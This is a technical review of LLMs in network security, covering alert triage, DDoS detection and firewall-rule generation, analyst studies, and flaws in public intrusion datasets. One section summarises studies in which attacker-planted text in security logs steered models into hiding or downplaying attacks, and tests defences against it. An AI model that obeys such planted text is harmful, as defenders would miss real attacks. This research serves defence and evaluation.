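Training can make a model's stated confidence meaningless. Canale fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to sort security alerts, using example answers that all stated a confidence of 0.9. The resulting models gave 0.9 for every answer, so a rule based on confidence would treat every answer the same. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, then adjusting it on alerts not used in training, but did not test this.

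### Measuring hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that the model's input does not support. The term covers several kinds of error that need different tests. Invented facts are the easiest to detect, because software can search the input for each quoted string, event number or value. In Canale's tests of alert triage, the models dismissed many real attacks, but no answer cited an event missing from the evidence, so these errors came from poor judgement rather than invented events.

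Chen and colleagues do not describe a similar check in Holmes. Their software rejects reports with missing fields or wrong data types, but the quotation rule is an instruction in the prompt. They write that the rule significantly reduces hallucinations, but they did not test Holmes without it.

Misread evidence is harder to detect because the cited value is real. In the eX-NIDS study, one of Llama 3's explanations described source port 54611 as suspicious, although operating systems routinely choose temporary ports in that range. Searching the flow record would confirm the port number, but finding the mistake requires an expert or at least a reference answer.

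A researcher could also alter the evidence and check whether the conclusion changes. For example, swapping the SYN-only and ACK-only figures in a Holmes evidence file should change the label from one type of flood to the other. If the label stayed the same, the quoted figure did not determine it. This test needs no expert and could cover thousands of files.

A model can give unsupported advice even when its diagnosis is right. The best way to test the advice is to apply it to realistic traffic and see what it blocks.

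### Turning a diagnosis into a firewall rule

ShieldGPT, a 2024 system by Wang, Xie and colleagues, was one of the first to use an LLM for DDoS response. According to the survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, it classifies the attack, then prompts an LLM to write an explanation for the operator and rules for iptables, a Linux firewall. It automatically checks the rules' syntax and meaning. The survey also reports that Louro and colleagues found existing LLMs had little or no success at writing firewall rules until the researchers fine-tuned them. A human expert checked those rules before use.

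The survey lists four measures for judging a response:

- Time to mitigation, which it counts from detection until the new rule takes effect.
- Residual attack traffic, the share of attack traffic that still reaches the victim.
- Collateral damage, the share of benign traffic that the rule blocks.
- Rule complexity, such as the number and length of the rules.

Suppose a network under a DNS amplification attack receives nine million attack packets and one million benign ones, including 20,000 replies from outside DNS servers that its users depend on. A rule that drops all UDP packets from source port 53 would stop the whole attack and block only 2% of the benign packets. But those users could no longer look up domain names, and much of their other traffic would soon fail. Limiting the rule to large replies would probably do less harm. Researchers should therefore check whether services still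 work, as well as count blocked packets.

An LLM also has to improve on simpler ways of writing rules. Anomaly2Sign, which derives rules from decision trees, puts them in place within 1.5 seconds of detection, and another system based on decision trees takes less than seven seconds. The reported results for both are nearly perfect on labelled traffic. The survey found no mitigation times for the LLM systems. According to the survey, LLMs are for now better suited to helping with offline analysis than to writing rules during an attack.

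*Toward Intelligent and Secure Cloud* (2024) tests a language model's advice by carrying it out. Its prototype, LLM-PD, assesses a simulated cloud system under a SYN flood or a slow HTTP attack, chooses defences and adjusts them as conditions change. The attacks came from only two machines, so blocking their two IP addresses could stop them. A large botnet or a flood with forged source addresses would be a much harder test.

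### Text planted by an attacker

An attacker can put text meant for an LLM in packet contents, domain names and web requests, but has little room to do so in flow records.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how text planted in security logs affects GPT-4o-mini. They created artificial logs, added such text to 120 malicious entries in each test, and asked the model to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Text that posed as a trusted part of the log, or as a message from someone with authority, was much more effective than direct commands to the model, which almost never worked.

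Summaries were the most vulnerable. In the worst case, 96% of them omitted the attack, played it down or called it harmless. Most of these did not explicitly label the attack benign, so software that searched only for that label would have missed them.

The researchers tried three defences: marking log fields as untrusted data, marking them and filtering suspicious phrases, and marking them and limiting the model to a fixed set of answers. With the third defence, the planted text's average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages include types of planted text that hardly ever worked, and for the two effective types the average fell from about 51% to 24%. The tests used one small, older model and artificial logs, and newer models may be more resistant.

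Canale's tests included a newer model, Gemini 4, and a smaller Gemini model. Fixed commands in the planted text changed none of Gemini 4's verdicts and only one of the smaller model's. Canale then had another LLM write innocent-sounding explanations for the malicious activity and try again after seeing each verdict. This hid 56% of the remaining attacks from the smaller model within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it hid 17% on the first attempt and no more in the next three.

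Limiting which alerts the LLM could close reduced these figures to 30% and 8%. In Canale's complete system, where the most serious alerts bypass the LLM, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and hid none of them.

False explanations are hard to filter because they need not contain instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences look for instructions and largely miss false statements. One such defence, which marks untrusted text, had reduced the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2%. However, false statements do not always work. In a 2026 study by Thornton, which the paper cites, comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

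Attackers might be able to mislead Holmes by planting text in packets, because its evidence file includes readable excerpts from them. Its quotation rule would not prevent this, since the planted text would be in the file. Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack, although the incident with web text suggests that even ordinary packet contents may distract the model. An operator could reduce the risk by giving the LLM only counts and ratios calculated by other software, but this would remove the readable clues that helped Holmes identify LDAP and SNMP reflection.

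### Do analysts decide better or faster?

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 24 people to judge network traffic, first alone and then with GPT-4. All studied or researched cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst. They missed fewer attacks with GPT-4's help, but they also tended to accept its confident-sounding answers even when those were wrong. If operators respond the same way, a report like Holmes's on the ACK flood, with a stated confidence of 0.95, could discourage them from checking the flags.

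The improvement may not be entirely due to better reasoning. Each person judged only two samples alone, then two with GPT-4, so practice could have helped. Tariq and colleagues also told GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious until convincingly shown otherwise, which alone could reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms.

An assistant can be useful without writing explanations. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects the most relevant information about an alert without using an LLM. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend an answer. In a study of 13 non-experts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24% when the assistant made all its suggestions at once. Results were mixed when people exchanged suggestions with it over several rounds. Some of the benefit of an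 LLM assistant may also come from selecting evidence, which simpler software can do.

Houssel and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ziems and colleagues in which people read explanations of a decision tree's output and then took a quiz. Those who read LLM-written explanations scored 39.5% higher than those who read rule-based ones. The quiz tested whether they understood the tree's decision, not whether they made better decisions as a result. Ziems and colleagues also did not rigorously check whether the explanations were correct.

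The largest trial covered in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) tested Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant based on GPT-4, with 149 novices. Those who used it were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product without blinding, so expectations may have influenced the results. The survey also reports that HuntGPT, which adds an LLM interface to a conventional intrusion detector, reduced investigation time by 37% in a small study using the CICIDS2017 dataset.

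The survey also describes how 45 professional analysts at one organisation used GPT-4 over ten months. They sent 3,090 queries, an average of fewer than two per analyst per week. About 31% of the queries were about understanding commands, and 22% involved writing or editing text. These figures show that some analysts found the model useful for everyday tasks, but they do not measure whether the analysts handled incidents better.

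Only one of these user studies involved DDoS response. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* describes CyberGuardian, a fine-tuned Llama model that 23 participants used in simulated attacks to create firewall commands and lists of addresses to block. The survey reports no comparison with people doing the same work without the model.

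## Evidence from operators' networks, and how far public data sets resemble them

Researchers generated most of the attack traffic in the tests described so far by running attack tools in laboratories. The main exception is a second test of DoLLM, which used records of a real carpet-bombing attack. Its results are encouraging, but all the attack flows came from that one incident.

### DoLLM on a real attack

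In November 2023, attackers used a mixture of TCP, UDP and ICMP traffic to carpet-bomb a public cloud on the network of one of a country's three largest internet providers. Li and colleagues obtained 1,222 attack flows from the provider's scrubbing equipment and added 12,220 benign flows that the provider had recorded at about the same time. All the records came from routers that sampled one packet in 4,000.

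NetFlow doesn't record the maximum, minimum or standard deviation of packet length, so the models received six features instead of nine. Sampling probably removed more information. If a router samples only one packet of a flow, the packet count is one and the total bytes equal the average packet length, so the six features provide only two ports, a protocol and one packet length.

DoLLM had the highest accuracy, recall and F1. Its F1 was at least 20.6% higher than that of XGBoost, the small neural network and the support vector machine, and its recall was at least 33.2% higher. Recall can't exceed 1, so none of those three can have caught more than about 75% of the attack flows, though each had caught at least 95% in the balanced test on simulated carpet bombing. Li and colleagues don't claim the highest precision for DoLLM, which suggests that at least one other method matched or beat it.

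Training used 60% of the flows, choosing the best version of each model used 20%, and testing used the other 20%, which included about 244 attack flows and 2,444 benign ones. If DoLLM caught 90% of the 244, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, too small to explain its lead.

A bigger problem is that the training and test flows came from the same attack. As in the simulated tests, Li and colleagues divided the flows by random timestamps, so flows from one burst could be in both sets. A model could score well by learning this attack's ports and packet lengths, and still miss a different attack. They don't report testing DoLLM on the August 2022 attack, although they had packets from it.

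The random timestamps also spread the attack evenly through the data. Each sequence of 64 flows would contain about six attack flows, whereas a real attack may start with fewer and later outnumber the benign traffic. The attack flows came from equipment that had already detected the attack, so the test can't show whether DoLLM would find attacks that the provider's existing defences miss.

### When attacks are rare

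One flow in eleven was an attack in DoLLM's test. The share on a live network is usually much lower, and this affects how many alarms are right. With *A* attack flows, *B* benign flows, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = *A* × *R* ÷ (*A* × *R* + *B* × *F*)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 0.81%, roughly what RoBERTa achieved on familiar traffic in Atif and Ali's tests. The table shows how many alarms it would raise for every million benign flows.

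| Attack flows | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8,100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 996 | 8,100 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 9,960 | 8,100 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 99,600 | 8,100 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 996,000 | 8,100 | 99% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, but only 11% of its alarms are right with 1,000 attack flows, compared with 99% during a flood as large as the benign traffic. Half of the traffic in Atif and Ali's test sets was attacks, as in the last row.

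Most networks spend most of the day without a large attack. If this network carries a million benign flows a minute, the detector raises about 11.7 million false alarms a day. A ten-minute flood of a million attack flows a minute would add almost 10 million correct alarms. Precision would be 99% during the flood but 46% over the whole day.

Although precision is high during a flood, the detector still flags 8,100 benign flows a minute. If the operator blocks every flagged flow, legitimate users lose those connections.

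If there are 1,000 attack flows per million benign ones, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.011% for nine in ten alarms to be right. DoLLM's test on the provider's data included only 2,444 benign flows, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if DoLLM had raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.12%, and more than half of the alarms would be false at that rate. Showing that a rate is below 0.011% takes at least 27,000 benign flows without a false alarm.

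An operator can reduce false alerts by raising an alert only when many flows to the same subnet are flagged. If a subnet receives 1,000 benign flows a minute, about eight would be wrongly flagged. If these errors occurred independently, an alert set to go off at 30 flagged flows a minute would almost never go off by chance. In practice the errors tend to cluster, for example when a new application produces thousands of unusual but harmless flows.

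### How the public data sets were made

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity produced the three data sets that appear most often in this field. Its CICIDS2017 covers 40 hours over five days, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) explains that software agents generated the benign traffic, following patterns learnt from real people's network use, while researchers launched attacks from a separate network at set times. The program CICFlowMeter then turned the packets into about 2.8 million flows with some 80 features each.

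A year later the institute used a similar method on Amazon's cloud to create the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data set. The description on DagsHub, a site that hosts data sets, lists 50 attacking machines and a victim organisation with 420 PCs and 30 servers.

CIC-DDoS2019 is much smaller. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)* page lists a web server, a firewall and four PCs, with benign traffic that imitates 25 users. The institute launched the attacks one after another on two days, most of them for about ten minutes. The page's text and timetable differ on which day had 12 attacks and which had seven. The text also lists one attack as PortScan, a search for open ports, while the timetable lists it as PortMap, a reflection attack.

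These conditions differ greatly from those on an internet provider's network. CIC-DDoS2019 has one victim and one attack vector at a time, while carpet bombing can hit many addresses at once and combine several vectors. Twenty-five simulated users can't reproduce the variety of a provider's customers or a sudden rush of legitimate visitors. The laboratory recordings also contain every packet, so detectors can use features that aren't available to a provider with sampled NetFlow.

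### Errors in the flows and labels

Engelen and colleagues checked CICIDS2017 against its original packets and found that the program CICFlowMeter ended TCP flows too early. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a FIN packet, which signals that the sender has no more data to send, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually just an ACK and a FIN, became a second flow with the same label. These second flows made up 25.9% of the data set. In some cases they also led the program to swap the source and destination of a later flow, so that an attack flow could receive a benign label.

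The institute had labelled flows by address and time alone, so many "attack" flows were connections that never carried any data. Some came from bots that their controller had rejected, and others from attempts to reach a web server that had already stopped responding. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled these connections as attempted attacks. The table shows the effect on a random forest's F1.

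| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DoS Hulk (a web flood) | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest (slow requests) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bot traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

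Correction greatly changed the scores for bots and password guessing but barely changed the DDoS score, which was already almost perfect. The average F1, weighted by class size, stayed at 0.99 and so did not reflect any of these changes.

Some of the improvement comes from a change in the task. Engelen and colleagues counted attempted attacks as benign in the test, so the random forest no longer had to recognise a bot's failed connections as bot traffic. They argue that a detector can't tell from one empty connection whether it belongs to an attack, which is reasonable if the detector judges each flow separately. But a mass of unanswered connections is one of the clearest signs that a flood is working, and a method that compares flows, such as DoLLM, should be able to use it.

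Engelen and colleagues' table of flow counts also contains an error. It lists 447,362 attempted attacks, which is exactly the number by which benign flows fell after the TCP correction. The right figure is probably 9,103, the number of flows the attack classes lost when the researchers applied the new label.

Later audits found more problems. Lanvin and colleagues report misordered packets, duplicated packets and attacks not labelled as attacks in CICIDS2017 (*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, 2022). Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, 2022). Repaired versions of both data sets now exist, but Zaro still removed exact duplicates and flows with contradictory labels from the corrected CICIDS2017 before using it.

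Whether a method appears to work on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 can depend on the labels. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, retested CADE, a program that looks for traffic unlike its training data. CADE's F1 on infiltration, an attack from inside the network, was 0.9999 when it could use timestamps, because each attack took place in a short period. Without timestamps, its F1 was 0.05 on the original data and 0.996 on a corrected version. For password guessing over SSH, a remote login protocol, CADE scored 0.87 on the original data with timestamps and 0 on the corrected data without them.

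### Floods that one feature can identify

Correcting the labels doesn't make the attacks more varied. Every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 requested the Apache web server's default page. Flood found that, as a result, the server's replies totalled within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of these flows, and that no benign flow had that size.

Flood used this to test LUCID, a well-known neural-network DDoS detector. LUCID takes ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets, or 100 numbers. Flood gave a random forest three numbers: the flow's total TCP size, total packet size and duration. Both models reached an F1 score of 0.997. After Flood removed failed connections, the random forest made no mistakes.

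A single feature was often enough to detect an attack. The best feature gave an F1 of 0.99 for DDoS in CICIDS2017, and 0.99 to 1.00 for the three kinds of DDoS flood in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An LLM that scores 0.99 on these floods therefore does no better than a threshold on one feature.

The features that identify an attack can also change from one data set to the next. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the TCP window size at the start of a connection identifies DoS Hulk almost perfectly. In CICIDS2017, which has the same type of attack, a random forest with that feature didn't identify a single Hulk flow. This helps explain why detectors transfer so poorly between networks.

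Unrealistic network conditions can instead make traffic vary in ways unrelated to the attack. Senders retransmitted more than 15% of TCP packets in CICIDS2017, while the usual rate is at most about 3%. Flood thinks the resulting odd flows may keep scores just below perfect and so make the task look harder than it is.

To get more useful variety, Flood generated new web floods with 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth. Flood then grouped similar flows and compared pairs within each group. In the most uniform group of the original Hulk flows, 98% of pairs were nearly identical, compared with 62% for the new floods. Researchers could vary SYN floods and reflection attacks in the same way, but this would not make the benign traffic more realistic.

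Few researchers seem to have noticed these problems. Flood reviewed 38 papers, most of them from leading conferences, that used CICIDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 or similar data sets, and found little sign that the researchers had examined the original packets.

Flood did not audit CIC-DDoS2019. The institute also used CICFlowMeter for that data set, but the error with FIN packets should matter less there, because most of the attacks use UDP and a SYN flood never completes a connection. Repetitive attacks are a more likely problem. All four methods scored highly in the balanced test that Li and colleagues built from these floods.

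### NetRadar, a carpet-bombing detector without an LLM

Pan, Zhang and colleagues present another carpet-bombing detector in *NetRadar* (2026). One of them works at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and three also worked on DoLLM. NetRadar consists of small neural networks trained from scratch rather than a language model, and it runs at the gateway of the network under attack.

Every second, the gateway measures the throughput, packet lengths and gaps between packets for each server. The servers report how often clients requested their most popular resource, such as a file, and the total size of the resources requested. One small neural network compresses each server's measurements, and another sorts the results so that servers with similar traffic end up near each other. A classifier then compares each server with the sorted list of all 256 servers in the group and labels it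 as under attack or not.

Like DoLLM, NetRadar relies on the similarity of attack traffic and sorts its input to make that similarity easier to detect. When Pan and colleagues replaced the sorting step with the methods of two earlier models, which summarise the whole group, accuracy fell from 94.8% to about 86–87%. This is further evidence that comparing traffic in sorted groups helps, and that such comparison doesn't require an LLM. The researchers did not compare NetRadar with DoLLM, so it is unclear which is better.

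The only real attack data in the evaluation is a two-second recording from a cloud provider, covering 256 servers, 32 of which were receiving a SYN flood. Pan and colleagues used its pattern to build a longer attack that switched to new targets every two seconds. For two harder tests, they spread web attacks or copies of one ordinary download over 256 of 1,024 addresses. The benign traffic in all three tests came from CICIDS2017, and some of the web attacks came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each test lasted 120 seconds, 90 for training and 30 for testing. The table shows accuracy per packet.

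| Method | SYN flood | Web attacks | Copied download |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetRadar | 99.8% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| FlowLens (random forest) | 99.99% | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| Whisper (random forest) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 86.6% |
| Kitsune (autoencoders) | 99.95% | 63.2% | 89.9% |
| Lemon (traffic threshold) | 99.3% | 53.0% | 54.2% |

NetRadar came third in the SYN flood test, the only one based on a real attack. Its claimed improvement of up to 40.55% is its lead over Lemon, the weakest method, in the download test. In that test, it led FlowLens by 4.5 percentage points.

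Most of NetRadar's advantage in the download test came from the servers' reports. Without the reports, comparing servers with one another raised accuracy by only about four points over judging each server separately. A company that runs its own servers can collect such reports, but an internet provider usually can't see what its customers' servers are doing.

The published scores imply that NetRadar wrongly flagged about 4% of benign packets in the download test, where roughly half the packets belonged to the attack. They also imply that attack packets made up 53% of the test for NetRadar, 43% for FlowLens and 33% for Kitsune, although all three received the same traffic. The methods start their analysis at different points, so they may not have been scored on the same packets, which makes small differences between their scores unreliable.

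In a harder version of the test, attack traffic made up less than 10% of the total. NetRadar still found 85% of the servers under attack, with an F1 score of 0.874, which implies that about 90% of its alarms were correct. That is a good result for such a thinly spread attack, but it comes from a simulation. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes targets more than once a second could evade the system.

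### What operators have published

No operator appears to have published error rates for an LLM that detects DDoS attacks in live traffic. Li and colleagues designed a deployment for the national provider, but their results come from 13,442 stored flows. The tests of Holmes and of BERT on firewall events did not use live traffic either. The user studies of GPT-4 and Security Copilot did not measure DDoS detection.

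Limited access to data is part of the problem. Li and colleagues could extract only 1,222 attack flows "due to constraints", and had to encrypt the addresses. Pan and colleagues say privacy and hardware limits prevented them from getting a longer recording. Outside researchers also can't repeat a test on traffic that a provider won't release.

The attack statistics from Cloudflare, NETSCOUT, Nokia and Vercara don't measure any detector's error rates, whether or not it uses an LLM. A count of attacks stopped leaves out attacks the company failed to notice and doesn't show how many legitimate connections the company blocked.
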